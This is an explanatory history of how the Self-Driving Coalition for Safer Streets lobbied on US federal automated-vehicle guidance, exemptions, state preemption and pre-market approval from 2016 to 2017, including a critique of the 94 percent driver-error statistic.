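# How the Self-Driving Coalition responded to US federal guidance on automated vehicles, from the 2016 policy to AV 4.0

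## The coalition and the federal rules it faced in 2016

The Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets was an American lobbying group for fully self-driving vehicles. Ford, Google, Lyft, Uber and Volvo Cars announced it on April 26, 2016, and it later renamed itself the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA). Between 2016 and 2020, the US Department of Transportation (DOT) issued four guidance documents on automated vehicles, which recommended conduct but were not legally enforceable. At the coalition's launch, its spokesman, David Strickland, called for "one clear set of federal standards", which would be binding under American vehicle law. His law firm, Venable, reproduced the statement in *Multiple publications feature David Strickland's role with Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets* (2016). Commentators nevertheless often describe the coalition as preferring guidance to binding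 rules.

### Five competitors

The founders were rivals, but some were also partners. Google had worked on self-driving cars since 2009 and had covered almost 1.8 million miles on public roads by the summer of 2016, according to Holmes's *David Strickland on the urgent need for self-driving cars*. Ford was testing in a mock town in Michigan and had promised a high-volume, fully autonomous car by 2021. Volvo planned to put members of the public into 100 self-driving cars in Gothenburg. Uber was preparing to test a Ford car in Pittsburgh and had agreed to develop cars with Volvo. Lyft's partner was General Motors, which was not a founder.

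Strickland's official explanation for why the companies lobbied together was a shared commitment to bring the technology's safety benefits to consumers in the "safest and swiftest manner possible" (Strickland, 2017, *Testimony of David L. Strickland*). The press interviews of 2016 contain more practical reasons. *Meet the self-driving car industry's most important lobbyist* (Hawkins) reported that companies had until then lobbied Washington separately, with messages that overlapped or repeated one another. Strickland also told Griffith (2016, *Major Self-Driving Car Lobbyist Talks Safety, Risk, and Tesla Autopilot*) that large, well-funded firms would not be the only ones to deploy self-driving cars, and that a company that took unnecessary risks could turn the public against all of them. Careful firms with large investments therefore had a reason to want some regulation, because they had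 much to lose from a careless newcomer's crash.

The coalition confined itself to vehicles that never need a human to take over. Engineers sort automated vehicles by a scale from SAE International, a standards organization, which DOT adopted in NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016):

| SAE level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human does everything |
| 1 | The system sometimes assists with part of the driving |
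| 2 | The system performs parts of the driving; the human watches the road and does the rest |
| 3 | The system drives and watches the road in some conditions; the human must take over when it asks |
| 4 | The system drives without human backup, but only in certain places or conditions |
| 5 | The system drives wherever and whenever a human could |

The coalition focused on SAE Levels 4 and 5. In the spring of 2016 Strickland spoke only of "Level 4" because he was using an older scale from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of DOT that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards. That scale ended at Level 4, which covered roughly the same range as SAE Levels 4 and 5 combined.

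Strickland argued for skipping driver assistance because of human error. He told Griffith that human error plays a part in about 94 percent of crashes, and that the coalition believed in cars with "zero expectation that the human has to intervene". A driver-assistance system still depends on a person who may be drunk or looking at a phone. Strickland acknowledged that full automation was much harder to engineer.

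Strickland concluded more from the 94 percent figure than it supports. The figure comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. A footnote in NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2018) explains that researchers assigned each crash a "critical reason", the last event in the causal chain, and attributed that event to the driver in 94 percent of cases. A crash in which the driver made the last mistake may have had other causes too, and software that replaces the driver can make mistakes of its own. By June 2017 Strickland was making a stronger claim, telling Congress that 94 percent of crashes "are the result of driver error".

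The coalition's choice of full automation also distanced it from Tesla, whose Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode hit a truck in Florida, killing the car's driver. Strickland told Griffith that the Model S "is not a self-driving car", since Tesla expected the driver to watch the road, and that the coalition's members had made no policy statement on the crash. He told Holmes that no such crash should delay the move to autonomy. Four safety advocates, including the former NHTSA head Joan Claybrook, wrote to the agency that a technology could not deliver safety if companies rushed it into cars with "known deadly defects".

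### Strickland and the Stanford meeting

Strickland ran NHTSA from 2010 to 2014, and during his tenure the agency issued its first policy statement on testing automated vehicles on public roads, according to a conference biography, SXSW's *David Strickland*. He then joined the law firm Venable. Streetsblog USA (2014) attacked the move as an example of the revolving door between regulators and industry, pointing out that Venable's regulatory group represented many automakers, sometimes before NHTSA itself. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog raised the issue again in 2016, when it pressed for federal officials to commit not to go to work for the industry. Strickland's record as a regulator does not suggest that he opposed regulation, however. According to Hawkins, he had sought stronger powers for NHTSA and doubled the fine for manufacturers who were late with recalls.

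The coalition launched at a convenient time, perhaps deliberately. In January 2016 NHTSA (2016) had promised guidance on fully autonomous vehicles within six months, and it held two public meetings to collect views. The second was at Stanford University on April 27, the day after the coalition's announcement.

In his prepared remarks there, which the law firm Foley & Lardner quoted at length, Strickland's main complaint was that "inconsistencies in the regulatory environment" could greatly delay self-driving cars or deny them to people who would benefit. He asked that actions meant to improve safety "not foreclose Level 4 self-driving". In the quoted passages, he did not ask NHTSA to refrain from making rules.

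Other speakers at the hearing did ask for restraint, and their statements are easy to misattribute to the coalition. Lyft's representative, speaking for Lyft, said that regulations were necessary but that "regulatory restraint" was equally important. Toyota, which was not a founder, wanted NHTSA to set no performance requirements until the technology was on the market. Ford opposed any prohibition on vehicles that operate without a driver. Google's Chris Urmson said that more than 15 states had proposed their own laws, and he wanted NHTSA to define the states' role. These statements appear in *Silicon Valley Pleads For Less Regulation At Second Public Hearing*, a press report that Consumer Watchdog reposted.

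The prominent dissenter was John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, who held up a detached steering wheel and called it an essential way for humans to intervene. He wanted NHTSA to require a wheel, a brake and an accelerator in every autonomous vehicle. Disability advocates took the opposing position. Henderson (2016), in *NHTSA Automated Vehicle Operational Guidance Public Meeting*, argued that if a car may drive itself on Bay Area freeways in good weather, a disabled person should be allowed to use it there.

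Strickland told Holmes in an interview that the goal was a national regulation, and that "uniformity doesn't mean a weakened or a lesser standard". His example was a self-driving test car licensed in California, whose operator would have to stop at the state line and change the plates to enter Nevada legally. He accepted that some local differences would remain, such as the rules on turning right at a red light. Hawkins wrote that Strickland would press the federal government for as light a touch as possible and would urge regulators in some instances to pass no laws at all. This is Hawkins's wording, not Strickland's, but the two accounts are compatible because national rules can be both uniform and minimal. Strickland did not specify what the federal standard should require of a vehicle. He mentioned reliability of 99.99 percent to Holmes and 99.9999 percent to Griffith, but as engineering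 aims and not as a legal test.

### Standards, certification and the states

NHTSA can issue guidance recommending conduct at any time, but to impose binding requirements it must make a rule, which involves inviting public comment and weighing the evidence. Its most important rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, here called the federal safety standards. There are more than 60, and they set minimum performance requirements and test procedures for such things as brakes, lights, seat belts and airbags. By statute, each standard must be objective and practicable and must meet the need for safety. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, told Congress in November 2016 that new rules typically take years to come into effect and that relying on them alone would "stymie innovation", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Disrupter Series* (2017).

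No company may sell a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard. Under the American system of self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies, and NHTSA later picks vehicles from the fleet and tests them. In 2016, NHTSA had no power to require that cars be approved before sale, which is known as pre-market approval. However, it could order a recall when a defect posed an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covered the defective part.

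No federal safety standard covered the software that drives a self-driving car. A company could therefore fit that software to a car with an ordinary steering wheel, pedals and seats, certify the car, and sell it without any federal test of how well it drove. If the car drove dangerously, NHTSA could act afterwards.

The federal government has long regulated the vehicle, while the states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance and liability. A federal safety standard preempts, or overrides, any conflicting state rule on vehicle design. In *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety*, Vincent (2021), a former chief counsel of NHTSA, described a resulting gap in federal standards, which did not cover the vehicle's decision-maker because that had always been a human, and the states regulated human drivers.

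Driving software does not fit this division well because it is both equipment, which suggests federal control, and the driver, which suggests state control. In December 2015 California proposed requiring every autonomous car on its roads to have a steering wheel, pedals and a licensed driver in the seat, according to a Reuters story in Fortune (2016). Google opposed the proposal and asked Congress to give NHTSA new authority. Federal guidance could not have settled such a dispute because it lacks the force of law and does not displace state rules, so a company that wanted to keep states from regulating vehicle design needed binding federal law.

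### A car without a steering wheel or pedals

Google wanted to build a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal, which California's proposal would have excluded. It feared that passengers might use these controls to override the software and make the ride less safe. In November 2015 it asked NHTSA how such a car could meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA (2016) answered standard by standard in a letter of February 4, 2016.

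The agency agreed to treat the software as the "driver", but this helped less than one might expect, as these examples from the letter show.

| Federal safety standard | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No. 135, brakes | A foot control activates the main brakes | The car has no pedal |
| No. 108, lamps | A hand-operated control can cancel the turn signal; the driver's hand or foot switches the headlamp beams | The car has no such controls |
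| No. 101, controls and displays | The driver can reach the controls and see the warning lights | NHTSA has no test of what software can "reach" or "see" |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a camera show the driver the area behind the car | NHTSA has no test of whether sensor data is as good |
| No. 126, stability control | Test procedures measure the angle of the steering wheel | There is no wheel to measure |

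The brake and lamp standards plainly refer to the driver's foot, and NHTSA may interpret a standard but not rewrite it. The wording on controls and rear visibility can be read to cover software, but NHTSA would have no way to check the manufacturer's certification. For stability control, the obstacle is the test itself. NHTSA agreed with Google that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel, but the car fails because so many requirements presuppose one. Another Reuters story, in Fortune (2016), was therefore not quite right to refer to federal regulations "requiring equipment like steering wheels".

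The lasting remedy would be to amend the standards by rulemaking. Until then, NHTSA suggested that Google apply for an exemption, which is permission to depart from a particular standard for a limited time. Under the main provision, section 30113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must find that the exemption serves the public interest and meets one of four further grounds. Two of these suit a self-driving car. One is that the exemption would ease the development or field evaluation of a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard demands, and the other is that the vehicle as a whole would be at least as safe as one that complies. On either ground, the exemption may cover no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period, and it lasts at most two years, after which the manufacturer may apply for renewal. A manufacturer could therefore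 sell at most 5,000 exempted vehicles before renewal, very few for a company planning high-volume production.

The 2,500 cap limits sales of exempted vehicles, though press reports sometimes treat it as a cap on all self-driving test fleets. A test car that keeps its controls and meets the standards needs no exemption, so the cap does not apply to it. Since December 2015 the law has also allowed established manufacturers to put any number of noncompliant vehicles on the road solely for testing, if they agree not to sell them afterwards. This favored Ford over any technology company that had never built and distributed certified cars. Section 30114 also lets the Secretary exempt vehicles for research or demonstrations, with no fixed limit on the number. The cap mattered most to companies that hoped to move from testing to commercial use with a car no human could drive.

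DOT's four guidance documents appeared over the next three and a half years:

- September 2016: *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*
- September 2017: *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*
- October 2018: *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, known as AV 3.0 ("AV" is short for "automated vehicles")
- January 2020: *Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies*, known as AV 4.0

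## The 2016 policy and the 15-point safety assessment

DOT published the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* on September 20, 2016, and expected to revise it about once a year. It chose guidance over a rule because guidance was faster. At a hearing that December, NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, said that three of the agency's last four safety standards had taken eight to ten years (transcript, NHTSA, *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Public Meeting*, 2016).

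The policy had four parts. In the Vehicle Performance Guidance, NHTSA described good practice in designing and testing vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5 and asked companies to report on how they followed it. The Model State Policy divided regulation between the federal government and the states. In the third part, NHTSA explained its existing powers and promised to rule on simple exemption requests within six months. The last part, "Modern Regulatory Tools", listed 12 powers and resources that NHTSA might need in future, including pre-market approval, larger exemptions and the authority to order immediate action against an imminent hazard.

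The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release, *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016), presented the policy as a break with the department's habit of enforcing standards after vehicles went on sale. The department now wanted to discuss safety with manufacturers while they were still developing the technology, mainly through the safety assessment, a letter covering 15 areas.

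### How the assessment would work

| Area | What the company would address |
|---|---|
| Data recording and sharing | How it records crashes, failures and near misses, and how it shares the data |
| Privacy | How it protects data that could identify a user |
| System safety | How its design process guards against malfunctions and software errors |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | How it finds and handles threats from hackers |
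| Human-machine interface | How the vehicle and the people using it communicate |
| Crashworthiness | How the vehicle protects its occupants in a crash |
| Consumer education and training | How users learn what the system can and cannot do |
| Registration and certification | How it identifies its systems to NHTSA and certifies the vehicle |
| Post-crash behavior | How it keeps a damaged vehicle from driving itself |
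| Federal, state and local laws | How the vehicle obeys traffic law, and when it may depart from it for safety |
| Ethical considerations | How the software resolves conflicts between safety, mobility and legality |
| Operational design domain | On which roads, at what speeds and in what weather and light the system works |
| Object and event detection and response | How the system notices and reacts to traffic, pedestrians and hazards |
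| Fallback | How the vehicle reaches a safe state when the system fails or a human does not take over |
| Validation methods | How it tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road |

NHTSA addressed the request to anyone planning to test or deploy such a vehicle, including carmakers, suppliers and driverless taxi companies. The company would send the agency's Office of the Chief Counsel a separate letter for each automated system. It would mark each area as meeting the guidance, not meeting it, or not applicable. An authorized official would sign and date every answer, which NHTSA hoped would make someone inside the company take responsibility for it.

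The letter was due at least four months before the company began testing a new automated feature on public roads. A significant update, such as software that let the car drive on a new type of road, would call for a new letter. NHTSA could not start this process until it completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal requests for information. Companies with vehicles already on the road would have four months after that review to submit their letters.

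NHTSA could read the letter and ask for more detail, but it could not reject it or hold back the car. A company could answer "does not meet" 15 times and still lawfully sell a vehicle that complied with the federal safety standards. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which lobbies for stricter safety laws, complained at the December hearing that if NHTSA asked for more, the manufacturer could "simply say no thank you".

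Recalls remained the agency's means of compelling companies to act. On the day it released the policy, it also issued a bulletin warning that a partly automated system might count as defective if it did not account for inattentive drivers. The safety assessment letter might still have put some indirect pressure on companies. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, suggested at the hearing that NHTSA could look "a little more favorably" in its investigations on companies that had filed one.

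### From request to requirement

Companies had reason to doubt that the assessment would stay voluntary. NHTSA had written that the reporting process "may be refined and made mandatory through a future rulemaking". At the December hearing, a speaker for the state motor vehicle administrators referred to data that NHTSA "will require" manufacturers to record. Josh Fikentscher, of NHTSA's staff, then said for the record that the guidelines were voluntary and that the agency was not requiring anyone to submit anything "yet".

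The states could act sooner. In the performance guidance, NHTSA wrote that it did not intend states to codify the document as law. In the Model State Policy, however, it recommended that applications for testing permits state that each vehicle "follows the Performance Guidance set forth by NHTSA". California's draft rules adopted this suggestion, requiring manufacturers to certify that they would test in accordance with the guidance. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained about the requirement in *Coalition provides comments on California’s proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles*. (The coalition in that title is R Street and its allies, not the Self-Driving Coalition.) Under such a rule, a company that declined to follow the federal guidance could not test on California's roads.

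Two trade groups raised the contradiction with NHTSA in December. Global Automakers, whose members included Toyota and Honda, foresaw a "two-step regulatory system" in which a state might decide that a vehicle breached the guidance even though NHTSA thought it complied. The Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, which represents suppliers, feared that the guidelines would become de facto requirements, according to NHTSA's *Summary of Comments at December 12, 2016 Public Meeting* (2016). Smith also found the policy "a bit of two minds", but he was more comfortable with where it might lead. He said that if states made the letter a condition of using their roads, the letter and NHTSA's existing powers could amount to pre-market approval "in a soft form". His account supports the industry's fear, since he had no reason to exaggerate the threat.

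R Street and two other free-market groups went further, telling the agency that its guidelines "would upend five decades of federal auto-safety policy" by embracing pre-market approval, according to R Street Institute's *R Street, CEI and TechFreedom ask NHTSA to revise autonomous vehicle guidance* (2016). This was an overstatement, since Tim Mullens, a DOT lawyer, described the passage on pre-market approval as "floating the idea", and the department had no power to adopt the system on its own. But the four-month lead time somewhat resembled an approval process, because a company that honored the request would file its letter and then wait, although NHTSA would make no decision at the end.

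### The coalition's two responses

The Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets (2016) first responded on the evening of September 19, when the text came out. It called the guidance "an important step forward" towards a national framework. It supported guidance that would standardize policy "across all 50 states" and invited state policymakers, who had "complementary responsibilities", to work with it. It did not mention the 15 points or pre-market approval. It expected the document to inform "future regulatory and legislative efforts" and did not present guidance as a substitute for law.

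Strickland was more specific about compliance in the press. If a manufacturer did not follow the guidelines, "it will be open and apparent", he said in the Associated Press' *Innovation, safety sought in self-driving car guidelines* (2016). Two weeks later he told TechCrunch that firms could "make the decision to not comply and be within their rights". The two remarks are consistent if he expected publicity to push companies to comply. That would have required companies to write candid letters and the public to have access to them, and NHTSA could guarantee only the public access.

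The coalition's formal comments, filed on November 22, were more demanding. AFP's *Self-driving car group urges US regulators to clear road* (2016) quoted three requests:

- NHTSA should "affirmatively discourage" states from creating a patchwork of inconsistent laws.
- It should amend the federal safety standards so that manufacturers could self-certify cars "without the presence of, or capability to use, human operator controls".
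- Congress should let NHTSA allow larger fleets than the existing limit of 2,500 vehicles.

The coalition also wanted exemptions to last longer than two years, according to Gardner Web's *Lobby Group Urges Nationwide Rules on Autonomous Vehicles*.

The coalition wanted NHTSA to be firmer with the states and more permissive about vehicle design. Reporters disagreed about whether it wanted more regulation or less, and each was partly right. Gardner Web wrote that the coalition was asking for clearer and stronger guidance, while Government Technology reprinted a Pittsburgh newspaper's report under the headline *Driverless Vehicle Makers Urge Feds to Loosen Guidelines*.

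Guidance could have met only the coalition's request about state laws, because binding law governed vehicle controls and the exemption limit. So the coalition was asking for binding federal action within two months of welcoming voluntary guidance. But the changes it wanted to the standards and the exemption limit would have removed restrictions on its members. AFP also reported the coalition's call for a national framework of rules, without any detail of what the rules would require of driving software.

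At the December hearing, Strickland read a statement for the coalition that again raised the issue of state regulation. He was concerned that the policy left states leeway "to fill in gaps and build their own regulatory framework". Texas legislators had held a hearing on automated vehicles only the week before. Strickland asked NHTSA to use its "existing authority" to guard against overlapping state regulation, and he urged any state that wanted to act to start by removing laws that impeded testing. But without a federal safety standard for driving software, NHTSA could do little more than discourage states from writing their own rules.

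### Pre-market approval

In December, Strickland represented the coalition on a panel about pre-market approval, where he addressed both that idea and the 15 points. "I don't think a premarket approval scheme works at all," he said. Press accounts of the November comments do not mention pre-market approval or give the coalition's view of the 15 points.

His most substantial argument was that no test could show that self-driving software would handle every situation a driver meets. A conventional safety standard specifies a maneuver and a result, such as stopping within a certain number of feet, but driving as a whole is too varied for a standard of that kind. The regulator would instead have to examine how the company developed its software, observe the fleet on the road and order a recall if the cars performed badly.

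Strickland also thought that approval would lead the public to expect more safety than it could deliver. He said that drug companies used federal approval as a shield for the "lowest common denominator". European regulators approve a type of car before sale, and he compared this to how he prepared for exams in college. The manufacturer would "cram like hell for one car", and the regulators would then leave that car alone. Approval would also delay a technology that might have helped some of the 35,092 people who died on American roads in 2015.

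The testing argument is good, but it also counts against self-certification, as Strickland acknowledged. If nobody can write an adequate test of driving, manufacturers have nothing definite to certify. His solution relied heavily on liability and recalls, which deal with dangerous software mainly after it has reached the road. The argument about delay assumes that the cars would be safer than human drivers, and part of the purpose of an approval process would be to find out whether they were.

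Smith shared the worry about delay and doubted that NHTSA had the staff to approve every design. But he argued that approval was a matter of degree, and that a developer might only have to notify the regulator, which could then object. He favored what he called a public safety case, in which the company would explain what it meant by safety and how it would measure and monitor it over the life of the system. Strickland did not object to this, but he described it as "a more robust interaction on the self-certification process" rather than approval.

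He viewed the 15 points the same way. He liked that NHTSA was asking the company to "explain to us your process of what you did" rather than prescribing a design. He did not say whether the letter should be mandatory.

Two of the coalition's positions were in tension with its opposition to approval. Strickland told the panel that companies entering the field should have enough capital to pay for their mistakes, and that newcomers might have to offer NHTSA more proof "upfront", though he did not want the barrier to be high enough to keep out small innovators. The coalition was also asking for larger exemptions, which are a form of permission before sale. Another panelist made the connection explicit, suggesting that approval could be an alternative route to market for vehicles that did not fit the existing standards; the coalition objected to requiring it for every vehicle.

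### Aviation and shared data

The policy included an appendix on the tools of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Government Technology described the 15-point checklist as loosely modeled on the FAA's oversight of airlines. Strickland told reporters on November 22 that a fully automated car should not be regulated like an airplane. He said nothing happened in aviation "without the FAA saying so".

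The FAA's chief counsel, Reginald Govan, largely confirmed this at the December hearing. His agency certified the aircraft, its parts, the pilot and the mechanics, and he credited the system with an excellent safety record. But he added that the FAA could no longer keep up with new technology this way and was moving towards standards that set a level of performance and let companies choose how to reach it. Aviation was therefore a less simple model for pre-market approval than its supporters or Strickland suggested.

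Airlines also share safety information with each other and with the FAA, and Govan said they did not compete on safety. He suspected that carmakers were less open. NHTSA wanted each company to plan how to share crash and other relevant data with other companies, after removing anything that could identify a user. It also saw value in data on near misses that every developer might learn from.

Strickland accepted some sharing but not an open-ended duty. He said companies that had worked hard to solve a problem should not have to "just openly share it with the rest of their competitors". He suggested that they could identify "edge cases", the unusual situations that confuse the software, and each work out its own solution. This was close to NHTSA's request, which covered data about events but not the software itself. Global Automakers was concerned that a company might put commercially sensitive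 information in its letter before NHTSA had a process for protecting it.

### The case for mandatory reporting

Consumer groups objected to the voluntary approach from the start. Marta Tellado, the president of Consumer Reports, said on the day of the policy's release that it had "a lot of bark, but not enough bite". In its filing of November 22, Consumer Reports (2016) accepted that NHTSA had chosen the right 15 topics. It thought companies would probably send the letters, judging by what they had said at a public meeting on November 10, but it worried that they would send "only the bare minimum".

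Consumer Reports therefore asked NHTSA to begin a rulemaking as soon as practicable. The rule would set minimum responses for the letter, so that companies could not simply tick boxes. It would also require manufacturers to register vehicles at Level 2 and above, hand over the data behind their safety claims, and report every hardware or software update to a safety-critical system. Consumer Reports also wanted NHTSA to encourage independent testing in addition to the manufacturers' own.

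Marc Scribner of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told the December hearing that it was too early to make the letter mandatory because nobody had yet settled which data NHTSA needed for safety and which a developer could keep private. He allowed that a mandate might be justified later. His objection is weaker against Consumer Reports' proposal than against an immediate mandate, because a rulemaking would have let companies argue about which data they should have to share.

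The Center for Auto Safety's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Comment* (2016) went further and called for binding safety standards as soon as automated vehicles reached the road. The group noted that a manufacturer could certify a car under standards that did not "begin to contemplate" automated driving, while DOT was urging the states to leave vehicle performance to the federal government. Recalls were the remaining safeguard, but the group had little confidence in NHTSA, which had been slow to act on General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags and had needed NASA's help to investigate whether software was causing Toyotas to accelerate suddenly. The group also quoted Strickland's remark that firms were within their rights not to comply. It took this as support for the fear NHTSA's Mark Rosekind had expressed to the *Wall Street Journal* that carmakers might take advantage of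 the guidelines because they were voluntary.

Consumer Reports agreed with the coalition that states often lacked the expertise to judge whether an automated vehicle was safe, and it wanted NHTSA to take the lead. They disagreed about timing. William Wallace, who spoke for Consumer Reports' policy arm at the December hearing, opposed any measure that would override state authority "without strong federal safety standards being in place". The coalition wanted NHTSA to hold the states back immediately. Under that approach, if a new standard took as long as the recent ones Hemmersbaugh had mentioned, the country could go most of a decade without state or federal rules on how well the software had to drive.

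The coalition expected to make progress with NHTSA and Congress during 2017, but Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before it filed its comments. Strickland told reporters that Trump was "clearly looking at having a lighter regulatory environment", but said he could not tell how this would affect the guidance.

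## Vision for Safety 2.0 and AV 3.0, 2017 to 2018

On June 27, 2017, Strickland testified as the coalition's counsel at a House subcommittee hearing on 14 draft bills about self-driving vehicles. NHTSA, which had neither an administrator nor an acting one, sent no witness. The subcommittee's chairman, Robert Latta, said state legislatures had seen 80 bills on the subject in the past year, according to the transcript published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Self-Driving Vehicle Legislation* (2018).

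### The coalition's requests to Congress

In his written testimony, Strickland asked for exclusive federal authority over the safety, performance and design of fully self-driving vehicles, and for easier exemptions from the federal safety standards. He supported five of the drafts, subject to some changes in wording.

| Draft bill | Law in 2017 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| LEAD'R Act | A federal standard displaces a differing state standard on the same aspect of performance | No state may regulate the design or software of an automated vehicle unless its rule is identical to a federal standard |
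| PAVE Act | An exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year | Up to 100,000 vehicles a year |
| ROAD Act | An exemption lasts up to two years | Up to five years |
| EXEMPT Act | Four grounds for an exemption | Two more: promoting public acceptance or commercial deployment of a new safety feature, and improving access for disabled people |
| MORE Act | Established manufacturers may test noncompliant vehicles | Suppliers, universities and new companies may do so too |

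Together, the PAVE and ROAD Acts would have let a manufacturer sell 500,000 exempted vehicles before renewing its exemption, instead of 5,000. The drafts would have created several advisory councils, on subjects such as disability and cybersecurity. On the coalition's behalf, Strickland suggested a single council with sub-groups.

He presented exclusive federal authority as "well established precedent", but the LEAD'R Act went beyond it. Existing law overrode a state's rule only where a federal standard was in effect. The draft removed that condition for automated vehicles, so states would have lost the power to regulate driving software even though NHTSA had no standard for it. They would have kept control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law, unless they used it to restrict vehicle design unreasonably.

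Alan Morrison, a law professor at George Washington University, told the subcommittee that he knew of no law in which Congress had preempted the states on a matter where no federal agency had acted. He thought this raised "serious constitutional questions". He probably overstated the constitutional problem, since Congress barred the states from regulating airline fares in 1978 while phasing out federal control. But his practical objection does not depend on the constitutional one, because airline passengers can compare fares, while few people can judge whether a car's software is safe.

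Strickland said 50 "mini NHTSAs" would be a disaster for the whole industry. Representative Doris Matsui of California asked the witnesses whether states should have a limited exception for essential functions, such as checking a driverless car's insurance. Strickland did not commit himself. He said the industry wanted certainty, but he could understand "conversations about particular areas where there is a vacuum".

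His main argument for larger exemptions was that NHTSA "lives on data". He said that only cars on the road could supply those data, and that 2,500 vehicles over two years were too few. With a larger fleet, the agency could "build the case for a future possibility of rulemaking". He presented exemptions as a step towards binding standards, but did not commit the coalition to supporting a particular standard or set a date for one.

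Morrison pointed out at the hearing that the existing standards were no barrier to testing, which weakens the argument. The cap applied only to sales of exempted cars. Strickland had a better case for the MORE Act, because the testing exception favored established carmakers over technology companies, and he asked Congress to reduce that discrimination.

William Wallace, of Consumer Reports' policy arm, objected that nobody had offered a safety reason for the 100,000 figure. He accepted exemptions for equipment that only a human driver needs, such as mirrors, but not for anything that protects people in a crash. He also wanted NHTSA to set public criteria for granting exemptions.

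Representative Peter Welch of Vermont asked who would decide that a fleet was ready for the road. Mitch Bainwol, of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, answered that NHTSA would, because it had to approve exemptions, but this was true only of cars that needed one. Strickland described the general rule more accurately, saying that manufacturers certify their own vehicles and that it would be "unprecedented" to require NHTSA to approve a fleet beforehand.

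In Morrison's summary, the industry considered NHTSA's voluntary guidance sufficient and thought the states should not interfere. This is about half right for the coalition. Strickland wanted Congress to bind the states by statute, and he expected rulemaking at some point. But he did not ask for any binding requirement on how well the software must drive, whereas Morrison wanted Congress to direct NHTSA to start writing standards immediately.

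### The 94 percent argument

Strickland's case for moving quickly relied on the claim that 94 percent of crashes result from driver error. In his written testimony, he concluded that fully self-driving vehicles were "very likely to significantly reduce fatal traffic crashes" because they remove human error from driving. He was more careful when he spoke, saying that 94 percent of crashes "have an element of human error". In September the coalition told the Senate that the same 94 percent were "the result of a human decision".

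The figure comes from Santokh Singh's short 2015 report on NHTSA's crash survey. It is the share of crashes in which the driver made the last mistake, and Singh warned against treating that mistake as the cause of the crash. Strickland observed this distinction in his spoken version but not in his written one. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao also misused the figure in her introduction to DOT's 2017 guidance, where she called human error the major factor in 94 percent of *fatal* crashes, although the survey was not limited to fatal ones.

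Even when read correctly, the 94 percent figure does not show how many of these crashes self-driving cars would avoid. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reexamined crashes from the same survey and estimated that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of them if their sole advantages were seeing better and never being drunk or asleep. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that the cars would also obey speed limits and other traffic laws, and so would prevent many more. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on how companies program their cars, which the 94 percent figure does not cover.

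Wallace told the House hearing that the industry's safety claims appeared to be "speculative or based on data held internally". Strickland held that deployment would supply the data. He was therefore justifying deployment by expected benefits that deployment itself was meant to establish. This argument would be reasonable for a small fleet whose results were public, but it is weaker for 100,000 cars a year from each manufacturer.

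### What changed in September 2017

The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) replaced the 2016 policy on September 12, 2017, with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, usually called Vision for Safety 2.0. It had only two parts, voluntary guidance for companies and advice for states.

| | 2016 policy | Vision for Safety 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 15 | 12 |
| What the company does | Sends a letter to NHTSA | Publishes a safety self-assessment |
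| Possible answers on each subject | Meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable | Considered during development, or not applicable |
| Timing | Four months before testing on public roads | Preferably before testing, with no need to wait |
| Advice to states | Have companies applying to test state that they follow the guidance | Do not make the guidance a legal requirement |
| Possible new powers for NHTSA | A list that included pre-market approval | No such list |

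The three subjects DOT dropped were privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. It also shortened "data recording and sharing" to "data recording". DOT still said companies should be able to give crash data to the authorities, but in that section it no longer asked them to plan how to share data with one another.

The new choice of answers may have mattered more than the shorter list. In 2016 a company that fell short on a subject was supposed to admit it. Now it could say it had "considered" the subject, which was true of almost any developer. Strickland had predicted in 2016 that it would be "open and apparent" if a manufacturer did not follow the guidelines. The new format made such lapses harder to see, even though every self-assessment would be public. DOT also told companies to leave out confidential business information, so the public document would contain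 less than a regulator might want.

DOT stated that assessments were "not subject to Federal approval" and that it had no mechanism to compel anyone to produce one. Both had also been true in 2016, but industry groups had feared that the letter would become a condition of testing, and the new wording addressed that fear directly.

The coalition had made three main requests in November 2016, and the new guidance met one of them in part. DOT "strongly" encouraged states to leave the safety design and performance of automated vehicles to the federal government, much as the coalition had asked. But DOT also said that state policies need not be uniform, only consistent enough to allow innovation, and it could not enforce even that consistency. The other two requests, on human controls and larger exemptions, could not be met through guidance. The statement about federal approval also suited the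 coalition, since Strickland had argued against pre-market approval in December 2016.

This evidence doesn't show that the coalition caused the changes. NHTSA (2017) said it had based the new guidance on public comments, but other trade groups had made similar complaints about the states, and the new administration favored lighter regulation anyway. The coalition is not known to have asked DOT to drop privacy or ethics from the list. Of the changes to the list, the shortened data section comes closest to the views of Strickland, who had resisted an open-ended duty to share data with competitors.

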